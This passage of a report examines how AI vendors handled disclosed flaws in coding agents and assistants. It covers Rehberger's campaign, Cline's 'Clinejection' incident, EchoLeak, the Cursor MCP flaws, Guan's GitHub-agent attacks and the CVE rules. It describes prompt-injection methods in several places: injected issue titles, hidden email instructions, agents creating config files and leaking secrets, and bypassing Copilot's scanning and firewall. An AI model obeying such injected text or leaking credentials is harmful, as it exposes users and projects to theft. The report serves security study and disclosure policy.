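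Windsurf's flaws carried over into a Google product. Rehberger writes in *Hijacking Windsurf* that Windsurf acknowledged his reports and then answered none of his questions. Google later built its code editor, Antigravity, on Windsurf. Rehberger tested Antigravity and reported five serious flaws in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, researchers had already reported these flaws in Windsurf. Publication of the Windsurf flaws should at least have warned Google before it reused the software.

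The security company Adversa AI also lists continuing risks in two of the unrepaired products, though it doesn't date its ratings. *Devin Agent Security Risks* describes an agent that by default runs code and handles secrets without asking for approval each time. *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* still lists the ways Windsurf can leak data.

At least one repair was either incomplete or undone by a later change. Cursor closed the leak through diagrams in version 1.3, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), an October entry, describes the same kind of leak in versions up to 1.6.

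The best evidence that publication changed a vendor's behaviour is AWS's later warning to its customers. AWS had asked Rehberger to hold back one of his Amazon Q posts for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE. The day before he published *Amazon Q Developer*, AWS declined to assign one, saying that the attack "first requires system compromise", a reason he found hard to understand. It also told him that it would not issue a public advisory for the invisible-text flaw. But on 7 October AWS published a security bulletin in which it named his campaign, described the flaws and told customers to upgrade.

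AWS had made those repairs in July and early August, so the posts can't have caused them. The posts probably led AWS to publish the bulletin, which came about seven weeks after the ones on Amazon Q. Customers with an old copy on their machines needed that warning. AWS has since become more open about such flaws. In August 2026 it published *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), a bulletin about a flaw in another AWS product that attackers could reach by prompt injection.

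### Bargury's objection

Michael Bargury, another security researcher, thinks the language of vulnerability disclosure is wrong for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that prompt injection can't be fixed. A vendor can block one prompt, but researchers will find another, often the same day. Calling the problem "fixed" makes users feel safe when they aren't.

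He says, "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." An agent that can do more for its user can also do more for an attacker who takes control of it, so each vendor decides how much risk to accept in exchange for a more capable agent. A successful prompt injection is a result of that decision. Bargury compares prompt injection to malware. When security companies find a new malicious program, they share its digital fingerprint with other defenders as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft and waiting for a patch, and nobody claims that blocking one fingerprint fixes malware.

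Bargury therefore wants more public demonstrations. He thinks customers can't make an informed choice about an agent without seeing vivid examples of what could go wrong, and that vendors won't hold back powerful features unless the public is watching. Vendors who ask for private reports imply that publishing is irresponsible, which he rejects. He still supports disclosure when a vendor has made a risky choice without realising it, but thinks the report should address the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt.

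The table supports Bargury's premise, since all the attacks relied on prompt injection and no vendor stopped prompt injection itself. But the repairs that vendors described were different from the kind he criticises. AWS made Amazon Q ask for approval before running the commands that Rehberger had abused. According to *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph appeared to strip invisible characters from the text before the model read it. Both changes work regardless of how the attacker words the prompt. Most of the repaired flaws were mistakes in architecture, which Bargury agrees vendors should hear about.

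AWS's fix for Kiro comes closer to his idea of a design choice. The fix made Kiro ask for approval in Supervised mode, but in Autopilot mode it can still change its own settings without asking. AWS can't remove that risk without removing some of the independence that Autopilot customers want, so it can help most by explaining the choice clearly.

Willison thought that most of the flaws vendors had left open couldn't be fixed without making the products much less useful, and he called some of the products "insecure as designed". His view fits Devin, which could use the internet freely and run whatever it downloaded, but not the leaks through images, which Sourcegraph closed in Amp without making it much less useful.

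OpenAI made a deliberate trade-off with Codex by leaving internet access off by default and warning users about turning it on. But one of the options was a ready-made list of 71 approved sites, and Rehberger found that it covered addresses where anyone could rent a server. In *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, he notes that OpenAI's documentation invited feedback on the list. OpenAI closed his report as "Not Applicable" and hadn't changed the list when he published, though removing one or two entries would have made little difference to users.

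Bargury's distinction is sound, but somebody has to apply it while a flaw is still secret, and a vendor that doesn't want to fix the flaw has a strong incentive to call its mistake a design choice. Rehberger's rule avoids this problem because it gives a vendor that can repair the flaw time to do so. If the vendor can't or won't, users get the public demonstration that Bargury wants a few months late. That delay is the rule's drawback, and it didn't help users of Devin, who could have limited the agent's access if they had known about the flaw.

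### Pressure before publication

All ten fixes were ready by the time Rehberger published, but the threat of publication may still have sped them up, as Project Zero's deadline may do for other fixes. Rehberger had been publishing flaws in AI products for years, so vendors would have expected him to publish these even without an announced campaign.

Most of the repairs came well before the posts, which suggests that the deadline was not the main pressure. Anthropic finished 66 days before publication, and AWS completed its four repairs about three to five weeks ahead. Only Cursor and Microsoft finished in the last week, and Microsoft's repair was part of its regular monthly release. Rehberger may also have chosen his dates to suit the vendors, since a researcher who knows that a patch is coming on 12 August can schedule the post for that day.

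So the quick repairs look more like the work of companies that handle security reports well. But those companies may handle reports well because researchers have embarrassed them before. Like Project Zero's record, the campaign has no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the speed came from the threat of disclosure.

The other five companies are better evidence about the effect of publicity, and the evidence is discouraging. Cognition had four months to respond to three sets of flaws. It acknowledged the report, ignored follow-up questions, and made no known repair when the details came out. Google had about ten weeks or more. Neither the deadline nor publication seems to have been enough to make these companies fix the flaws.

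One reason may be that the publicity was weak. Rehberger wrote mainly for security specialists, whereas reporters around the world covered Bing Chat and Grok. He also published nearly every day, so the blog focused on each product for only a few days. That suited a campaign meant to teach people about a whole class of flaws, but a vendor that wanted to ignore its own flaws could wait until he moved on to another company.

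## The Cline flaw, ignored for 39 days and repaired 30 minutes after publication

Cline was one of the coding agents in Rehberger's campaign, and its makers had not fixed the flaw he reported by the time he published it. About six months later, the researcher Adnan Khan published a more serious flaw, and Cline removed the vulnerable software within half an hour. Events over the next eight days weaken the strong support this quick response seems to give Schneier's argument.

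### From a public issue to the publishing credentials

Cline is open source, and its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public note to report a bug or request a change. On 21 December 2025 they added an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write a first response. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how this agent put at risk the credentials Cline uses to publish new versions.

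The agent's prompt included the title of each issue, so a stranger could write a title that the agent mistook for an instruction. This was dangerous because Cline had allowed the agent to run commands as well as read and reply. The agent's job had no access to the publishing credentials, but it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that used them to publish a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent's job could leave altered files there that would steal the credentials when the nightly job used them. Those credentials could publish finished versions of Cline as well as test versions.

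Khan tried the first step on his own copy of Cline's code, and Claude followed the instructions in the title every time. Prompt injection only gave an attacker entry, and the rest of the attack relied on an integration flaw that Cline could repair. Anyone who stole the credentials could send a malicious update to every developer whose copy of Cline updated automatically, and Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs.

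### Five messages and a blog post

On 1 January 2026, Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email to the address on Cline's security page. On 8 January he wrote to one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had raised the flaw in the company's chat group. On 18 January he sent the chief executive a message on X. On 7 February he emailed the company again and got a ticket number but no answer. He published on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and wrote that he doubted Cline would ever fix the flaw.

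Cline's own account agrees with Khan's. In *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) writes that Cline did not address the report until Khan published, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Cline also stopped its release jobs from using the shared files. Khan added a note to his post: "I guess full disclosure works?" He had tried coordinated disclosure first, but Cline never took part.

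The repair was quick partly because it had few drawbacks. Cline deleted a feature that saved its maintainers some work but that no customer depended on, whereas Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat annoyed users from the first day. The repair also lasted, because nobody could mislead the agent once Cline had switched it off.

### The token that Cline missed

Removing the agent didn't stop a thief from using any credentials already stolen. Cline also had to cancel those. It published its software through three online registries, and it replaced the credentials for the two that carry its extension for code editors. On the third, npm, which carries the command-line version, Cline deleted the wrong token (a long password for automated use) and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the one they had missed.

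On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and for one of the extension registries. He passed this on to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had cancelled every old credential, that it had checked every release since December and found nothing wrong, and that users didn't need to do anything. If Cline's later account is right, the sender did have working credentials for npm but not for the extension registry.

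At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except for an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to Likhith (2026) in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, but Cline took about eight hours to replace it and cancel the right token. The Hacker News (2026) cites StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. It also quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

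Users avoided serious harm only because the intruder chose to install something harmless. The intruder could have used the same token to distribute a password stealer. In the post, Khan had advised users to turn off automatic updates for the extension and to avoid updating the command-line tool until Cline dealt with the risk. That was good advice on 17 February, six days after Cline had said that no action was necessary.

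### Whether publication caused the attack

Eight days after Khan disclosed the flaw in a blog post, an unknown intruder used a previously stolen token to attack Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the intruder "exploited the same flaw", but Cline had removed the flaw by then. Whether the post led to the attack therefore depends on when the token was stolen.

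Khan had already noticed signs of tampering. Between 31 January and 3 February, six to nine days before he published, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that legitimate jobs very rarely do. The failures resembled traces left by an open-source tool Khan had written to demonstrate this type of attack. He couldn't tell whether a criminal or another researcher had caused them.

For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury, who objects to treating every prompt injection as a vulnerability, searched archived GitHub records with the help of an AI tool. He recovered a deleted issue that a stranger had opened in Cline's repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The title contained an injection that, according to Bargury, the stranger had copied from Khan's tests. The stranger closed the issue after about five minutes and changed its title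 to "user error".

Khan says in an update, partly reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, that he never tested openly on Cline's own repository and used a copy instead. But the copy was public, and his test issues had been visible there since 2 January. Bargury concludes that the stranger probably found them by watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

If so, the details leaked while Khan was still trying to report the flaw privately, much as the Linux kernel's secret fixes leaked through its public code, though this leak came from the researcher's side. Secrecy offered little protection anyway, because the security company Aikido had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration, and anyone who read its research could have looked for projects that made the mistake.

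Nobody has proved that the stranger from 28 January also published the 17 February release, though Bargury is highly confident of it. He suspects the stranger was a bug hunter making a point, because the same account had just attacked a test repository that another company had set up for bug hunters. The Hacker News reported that it was unclear who was responsible. Even without Bargury's reconstruction, the timing makes it hard to blame the post for the release. Someone who first learned of the flaw on 9 February had half an hour to start an attack before Cline removed the agent, and Cline cut the release jobs off from the shared files the same day.

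The post might still have affected when the thief used the token, since a thief who sees one stolen credential stop working has a reason to use the others quickly. That is speculation, and the thief waited eight days, which doesn't suggest much hurry. It is more certain that Khan's post led Cline to cancel the credentials for its editor extension. Had he stayed silent, whoever broke in might have been able to send an update to far more people than the roughly 4,000 who downloaded the altered command-line tool.

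### How much of the failure was due to haste

Microsoft had warned in 2010 that good repairs need time, and Cline deleted the wrong token while responding to a flaw that was already public. Haste plausibly explains that mistake, but it is a poor excuse for missing the live token afterwards, since Khan's warning came the next day and Cline then had a week to find it. Cline announced on 11 February that the job was done, apparently relying on the management page. It now requires staff to test whether an old credential still works.

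Publicity may have influenced which parts of the repair got the most care. Anyone could see from Cline's repository that the agent had been removed. Hardly anyone except Cline, npm and the thief could check whether the stolen token still worked, because an honest researcher wouldn't have had it. The hypothetical vendor that chose its fix according to what reporters could check had the same incentive. The visible part of Cline's repair was sound, but outsiders couldn't inspect the part that failed. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, which is better than relying on careful checks because there is no longer a long-lived token to steal.

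Cline's 39 days of silence did more damage than its rush to repair the flaw in the 30 minutes after publication. The stranger's attack came 27 days after Khan's first report. Five of the seven dated repairs in Rehberger's campaign were faster than that, so a response at the usual speed would have prevented the theft. Willison (2026) also blames Cline for failing to handle the report promptly.

If Khan had waited for a 90-day deadline to expire on 1 April, the stolen credentials would have kept working for another 51 days. Publishing earlier might have helped. RFPolicy, the template from 2000, allowed a researcher to publish after five working days of silence, which in this case meant around 8 January. If Cline had reacted as fast then as it did in February, it would have removed the agent almost three weeks before the attacker arrived, and the missed token would have done no harm because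 nobody had stolen it.

That calculation relies on knowing in hindsight that the repair took half an hour. If Cline had needed a month to redesign its software, publication on 8 January would have given attackers the full instructions for that month. Khan could guess that the repair would be easy, since his post recommended switching off the agent as an immediate remedy. A short deadline is easier to justify when the researcher can see that the vendor could make users safe in an afternoon than when the flaw is in the model itself.

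### A company that wasn't reading its reports

Khan was at least the third researcher whose private reports to Cline went unanswered. In Embrace The Red's *Cline*, Rehberger says he reported a leak of private data and other flaws on 29 May 2025. After 35 days without activity, someone opened a public issue complaining that nobody was looking at security reports. Cline closed it the same day without discussing the flaws. Rehberger published after more than 90 days, with the leak still unfixed.

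Mindgard, the security company that published *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), had slightly more success with Cline. It reported four flaws, three of them critical, on 27 August 2025, but Cline did not answer its three emails. On 28 October Mindgard asked on LinkedIn whether anyone had a contact at Cline, and a vice-president replied the next day. He promised better documentation but did not promise to change the software to deal with prompt injection. When Mindgard repeated its attacks on 31 October, they no longer worked, though it hadn't tested many variants and thought some might still succeed.

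Public pressure on Cline therefore had uneven results. A LinkedIn request that revealed no technical details got an answer within a day, but a public complaint on Cline's GitHub page had no effect. Cline repaired the flaw 30 minutes after Khan published the full details. Rehberger's post, which withheld the core of the working attack, is not known to have led to a repair.

Schneier's argument assumes that the vendor knows about a flaw and puts off fixing it because of the expense. A simpler explanation for Cline's behaviour in January is that nobody responsible had read Khan's report. The repair cost almost nothing, so it is hard to see why anyone who understood the danger would have refused. If so, the blog post worked mainly by alerting the people responsible, and a telephone call to the right engineer might have worked as well.

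Incentives help explain why nobody was reading the security inbox. Cline had known since the complaint in July 2025 that researchers couldn't get through, but it didn't fix the problem. Watching an inbox takes staff time, and a young company with a fast-growing product can save that time as long as nobody notices. After the February incident, Cline admitted that its response had been "unacceptable" and promised to monitor its reporting channels and set response times. Publicity may have done more to improve how Cline handles reports than to get the flaw fixed.

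Some evidence suggests that Cline kept its promise. When Oasis Security reported another critical flaw before publishing it in May 2026, the team "responded very quickly", one of its staff says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The speed of the repair is less certain. The article mentions a patched version, but OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), a database entry from 1 June, records that no patch was publicly available. The entry may have been out of date.

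Little of this applies to the large AI laboratories. They have staff who read security reports, so a researcher seldom needs a blog post to reach an engineer. Anthropic and OpenAI both answered Rehberger's reports on their coding agents well before he published. If a laboratory has read a report and decided not to act, publication has to persuade it to change that decision, and Cline's repair within 30 minutes doesn't show how often that happens. A laboratory also couldn't fix a jailbreak of its main model the way Cline fixed its flaw, which was to delete an agent it could spare.

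Large companies can also fix a flaw without telling their users. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies rewarded a researcher who had found similar prompt injections in their agents for GitHub, but didn't publicise the flaws. Cursor doesn't fully resemble either Cline or the laboratories. It had repaired Rehberger's flaw, so somebody there was reading reports. Yet according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor responded publicly to a critical flaw only after full disclosure, more than six months after the private report, and then argued that users shared the responsibility for preventing it.

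## AI coding tools and the CVE system

When a company fixes a flaw without telling anyone, customers still running the old version don't learn that they need to update. The CVE system addresses this by giving each publicly known flaw its own identifier and a public record. Anthropic's Claude Code received a CVE for the leak that Rehberger reported in May 2025, while AWS refused one for Amazon Q that August. Vendors and researchers argue over these identifiers because a CVE keeps a flaw on the public record long after press coverage ends.

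### Who assigns the identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), which are organisations authorised by the programme, assign most CVE identifiers. They include software companies, open-source foundations, bug bounty firms and researchers. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, the first chance to decide whether to assign an identifier.

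Suppose the company behind the office calendar assistant is a CNA, and a researcher has published that the assistant's account can delete entries. The researcher asks the company for a CVE. If it refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign the CVE within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. So if everyone keeps to the deadlines, the company can delay a CVE for a public flaw by about a week.

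A company that acts as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products has much more control while a flaw is secret. If the company decides that there is no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a formal dispute process, without the 72-hour deadline that applies once a flaw is public. A researcher who has accepted a bounty in return for silence can't publish the flaw to trigger that deadline. A rule added in August 2026 deals with part of this problem. A CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it, or it loses its right of first refusal.

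Other CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that a flaw exists, but there is no equivalent rule for accepting a vendor's denial. If a CNA still can't decide whether a flaw exists after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE identifier.

### Why a CVE is a standing form of publicity

Many companies run vulnerability scanners, programs that compare the software on their machines with lists of affected versions. When a CVE record names a version a company has installed, the scanner raises an alert. Someone has to install the update, switch the product off or explain why the alert can wait. If no update exists, the obvious next step is to ask the vendor when one is coming. The record also stays public, so a buyer comparing two products years later can still find it.

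The hypothetical vendor in the economic studies faced 90 days of bad publicity and could end most of it with a partial fix. A partial fix is less likely to end the pressure from an open CVE, because alerts continue until the record lists a fixed version. CNAs should assign a CVE whether or not a fix is available, so a CVE can put pressure on a vendor that hasn't acted. In practice, many CVEs come out with the fix, and then most of the pressure falls on customers to install it.

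Zafran, a company that helps customers manage security vulnerabilities, argues that AI problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. That is plausible, but Zafran provides no measurements to support the claim and has a commercial interest in it.

Scanners also can't inspect a service that runs only on the vendor's servers. A CVE for a hosted chatbot creates a public record and may prompt questions, but customers have no old copy on their machines to set off an alert.

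The growing number of CVEs may weaken their effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives a figure of 48,171 for 2025 and a forecast by the analyst Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 for 2026. Customers can't treat all of these as emergencies. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record shows that a flaw exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said he favours repairing a flaw rather than debating whether attackers could exploit it, because engineers there can spend longer on the debate than the repair would take.

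The records may also become less useful. NIST, the American standards agency, adds details that help companies sort and match CVE records. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), NIST announced in April 2026 that it would add these details only for flaws known to be under attack, flaws in software used by the federal government, and flaws in certain critical software. It gave the rest its lowest priority, with no schedule. A flaw in a small company's coding agent could easily be in that group.

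### EchoLeak and two flaws in Cursor

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an attacker could exploit it by sending an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. The user didn't have to click on anything. When the user later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material, follow the instructions, and leak the confidential text through an image address, as several of the agents in Rehberger's campaign did.

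Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. It still assigned the flaw a CVE, because its policy since 2024 has been to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. The CVE can't have sped up the repair, which was already finished, but it did put a prompt injection against a major product on the public record.

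The Cursor flaws involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps a settings file that lists the MCP tools it should start. Each entry can include a command to run on the user's computer, so anyone who controls the file can run programs there.

Aim Labs found that Cursor's agent needed approval to edit the tool configuration file but not to create it. If the file didn't exist, hidden instructions in a message the agent read could make the agent create it with an attacker's command inside, which Cursor would then run. This flaw became CVE-2025-54135. Check Point, another security company, found CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked users to approve a tool once and afterward checked only its name, so a colleague with access to a shared project could get a harmless tool approved and later replace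 its command with a malicious one. After the fix, Cursor asked for approval again whenever an entry in the file changed.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | About four months |
| Cursor, new settings file (CVE-2025-54135) | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 22 days |
| Cursor, swapped command (CVE-2025-54136) | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 13 days |

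Cursor had written a patch for the first of its flaws by 8 July, a day after the report, but users waited three weeks for version 1.3. The CVEs were useful because Cursor is installed on people's own machines, and anyone who hadn't updated was still exposed. Their usefulness also depends on the details of each record. Aim Labs gave 1.3 as the repaired version, but the CVE record for the flaw it reported gives 1.3.9, so a scanner that follows the record would also flag people who had installed 1.3.

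Both Cursor flaws were integration flaws, and Cursor could fix them by asking for approval at the right moment. The EchoLeak fix is less clear because Microsoft published little about it. Outsiders can't tell from the advisory whether Microsoft closed the route through which data leaked, trained a filter to catch similar emails, or did both.

### Three bounties and no identifiers

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three AI agents that work inside GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent. Guan had worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. An attacker could hide instructions in the title of a proposed change, the text of an issue or an invisible comment, according to Black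 & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*. The agent would then hand over the project's passwords and access keys.

The weakness resembled Cline's, since each agent read text from strangers while holding secrets. Google's agent posted its own access key in a public comment. GitHub's Copilot had more protections. In an account reposted by ThreatCluster, Guan described bypassing three that sat outside the model: a limit on the secrets Copilot could see, a scan of its output for secrets, and a firewall that restricted its connections.

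All three companies paid bounties for the reports. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) lists $100 from Anthropic, $1,337 from Google and $500 from GitHub. According to the news report that ThreatCluster carried, GitHub first called the problem a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March. Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and added to the security advice in its documentation. None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

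It's hard to attribute the missing CVEs to low severity. Anthropic had rated Rehberger's Claude Code flaw at 7.1, and that flaw got an identifier. The companies also accepted the reports and paid for them. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a flaw and assign it an identifier when people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The need for a public record was probably greatest at Anthropic and Google, because customers add their tools to their own projects. A project can stay on an old version, and its owner may have to change its permissions. GitHub runs its Copilot agent itself, so it could change the agent for everyone, although customers whose keys might have leaked would still want to know.

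The Register's article appeared four days after Guan's post, so a CVE may have followed later. The companies' silence couldn't have blocked one indefinitely, since the flaws were public and anyone could have taken the case to a Root. But until someone did, a project owner who relied on scanner alerts would have had no warning, and one who missed the news coverage would have had little reason to replace exposed keys.

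### The Model Context Protocol dispute

Also in April 2026, the security company OX Security published a complaint about MCP itself. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and in December 2025 gave it to a body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. By then OpenAI, Google and most major makers of AI coding tools had adopted it.

MCP lets an application use a tool on the same computer by starting it as a program and exchanging text with it. The application gives Anthropic's software kit a command, and the kit runs it without checking whether it starts a genuine MCP tool. This is convenient when developers write the command themselves. But if an application accepts part of the command from someone else, for example through a settings page on a website, that person can run any program on the server.

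OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live services. They estimate that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, though they found only about 7,000 servers reachable over the internet. They repeatedly asked Anthropic to restrict the kit to running commands on an approved list or tools declared in advance. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". It raised no objection when OX said it would publish, so the prospect of publicity doesn't seem to have put much pressure on the company.

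The Register and OX give conflicting accounts of Anthropic's reasoning. The Register quotes the company as telling the researchers that the design does "not represent a secure default", while OX reports that Anthropic considers it a secure default and expects developers to check any input. The "not" may be a slip, since OX's version better explains why Anthropic left the design alone.

ARMO, another security company, sided with Anthropic on the main point. It argued, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, that starting an MCP tool is no more dangerous than installing a package of someone else's code, which developers do every day. On this view, developers who let strangers write the command are at fault. Patch Day Alert disagrees, arguing that when a default leads to the same mistake in more than a dozen products, its designer is partly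 responsible.

Under the CVE rules, a flaw that comes from a shared specification gets a single CVE if there is no secure way to use the specification. Otherwise, each vulnerable product gets a separate CVE. OX's own evidence points towards separate CVEs, because some of the affected products fixed the problem without any change to MCP. Its table lists ten products, of which three had a patch, six had only a report on file and one had a warning. Two of the products share an identifier, apparently by mistake, so the table contains nine different CVEs.

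Separate CVEs are probably right under that rule, but they slow repairs. OX says it made more than 30 separate disclosures, and each product's developers had to read the report and write their own patch. A list of approved programs in Anthropic's kit would have protected applications as they updated to the new kit, but it would have broken some that start unusual programs on purpose. The CVE system put pressure on many small projects and very little on Anthropic, which was best placed to help all of them at once.

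OX could also have argued that the kit has an insecure default. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it produces surprising or poorly documented security behaviour, but may decline to do so if the behaviour is well documented and widely known. Anthropic can't settle the matter by repeating that the behaviour is expected, because the answer depends on its documentation and on whether the developers who use the kit expected the behaviour.

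### What "working as intended" can fairly cover

There is a good case for keeping many AI failures out of the CVE system. A CVE names a repeatable fault in particular versions of a product. For example, CVELogic lists CVE-2026-44470, a fault in a component of Anthropic's Claude Desktop app for Windows in versions before 1.3834.0. Customers can check their version, install a newer one and know they have dealt with that fault.

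A language model's tendency to follow injected text fits the CVE system poorly, because it affects every version to some degree and no update removes it. If every successful prompt got its own CVE, the system would fill up with variants of one weakness. A single CVE for the whole weakness would produce an alert that no customer could clear. The weakness fits better in the system's separate catalogue of weakness types, MITRE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), which has an entry for prompt injection that editors were still revising in 2026. The entry describes a type of mistake without attributing it to any particular product.

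The CVE Board, which governs the programme, has discussed a draft playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get a CVE. The working group that wrote it thought most of the problems arise in applications built on models, not in the models themselves. The August 2026 rules also clarify that getting past an inherently imperfect detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. The rule doesn't mention AI, but it fits safety classifiers, so a jailbreak that gets past one usually wouldn't count unless the classifier was useless to begin with or had a specific programming fault.

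OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its policy explicitly excludes jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, which OpenAI handles through other channels (OpenAI, 2025). Under the policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers. A flaw like EchoLeak, which received a CVE from Microsoft, would therefore probably not get one if it turned up in ChatGPT. The exclusion of server flaws is harder to defend than the exclusion of jailbreaks. The CVE rules forbid a CNA to refuse a CVE solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI, and they provide a label for flaws in hosted services. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy allows exceptions, but a customer whose data may have leaked has reason to want a record even when there is no update to install.

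Critics think that vendors use the real difficulty with models to excuse mistakes in ordinary software. The Register's opinion piece criticises AI companies for urging customers to adopt their tools and then calling the flaws in those tools expected behaviour, which leaves customers to secure the tools themselves. A vendor can call almost any flaw expected behaviour, since only the vendor knows what it intended. But the CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend entirely on the vendor's intentions, because it includes conditions that violate an "implicit security policy". For example, most people would know without a written policy that a stranger's comment shouldn't be able to extract a project's passwords.

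A CVE would make sense when the vendor could close the route with a specific change, such as a permission check or a narrower list of commands, because customers could then tell the repaired version from the old one. This holds even if the attack began with prompt injection. Both Cursor flaws qualify, and the flaws in the GitHub agents probably do too, since the agents' owners could have kept the secrets away from the part that reads strangers' text. A jailbreak doesn't qualify if the developer can only make it rarer. AWS's fix for Kiro is borderline because AWS changed one mode and deliberately left the other alone.

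### AI companies as numbering authorities, and how many flaws they have numbered

Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. It had no right of first refusal when the April disputes began. If its scope covers its own products, as a vendor's usually does, Anthropic now decides first whether flaws like those Guan and OX reported receive CVE IDs.

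The programme also wants AI companies to assign CVE numbers to the flaws that their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which a person must validate each finding and the company should propose a fix where it can. The pilot recommends testing the products of unresponsive suppliers, which could help in cases like Cline's. But participants may not assign numbers to flaws in another CNA's products, so an AI company can't use the scheme to record a competitor's flaws over its objections if the competitor is also a CNA.

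There is no agreed count of AI-related CVEs. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025), which left out most secondary products, found four in 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 in 2025 up to the time of writing. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026), which counts by company, listed 27 for Anthropic alone by 12 May 2026, the earliest from August 2025. The two counts measure different things, because many flaws in an AI company's products are ordinary software faults, such as the one in Claude Desktop. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) tries to separate these kinds of flaw by sorting records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the software that AI systems are built from, and attacks on AI behaviour.

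Even a perfect classification would miss the flaws to which vendors declined to assign CVE numbers. Anthropic's 27 CVEs may mean that its products had many flaws, that researchers examined them closely or that the company was willing to record what they found. A competitor that called every report expected behaviour would have fewer CVEs, and customers comparing the two companies might wrongly conclude that the competitor's products were safer.

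## Private reports of jailbreaks

The CVE system doesn't cover most jailbreaks, so a researcher who wants to report one privately depends on whatever channel the developer offers. Many AI companies offer none, and several of the largest accept reports of ordinary security flaws but not of jailbreaks.

### What developers agree to receive

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They checked each company's website, the main bug bounty platforms, search engines, and security.txt files, where websites can list a contact for flaw reports. They found that 168 companies had at least a contact address and 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel. Many of these companies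 are young, and the researchers suspect they put growth ahead of security processes.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by subject. Two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages and reached strong agreement. The team also traced changes in the policies through archived copies and found that the earliest mention of AI flaws dated from 2018.

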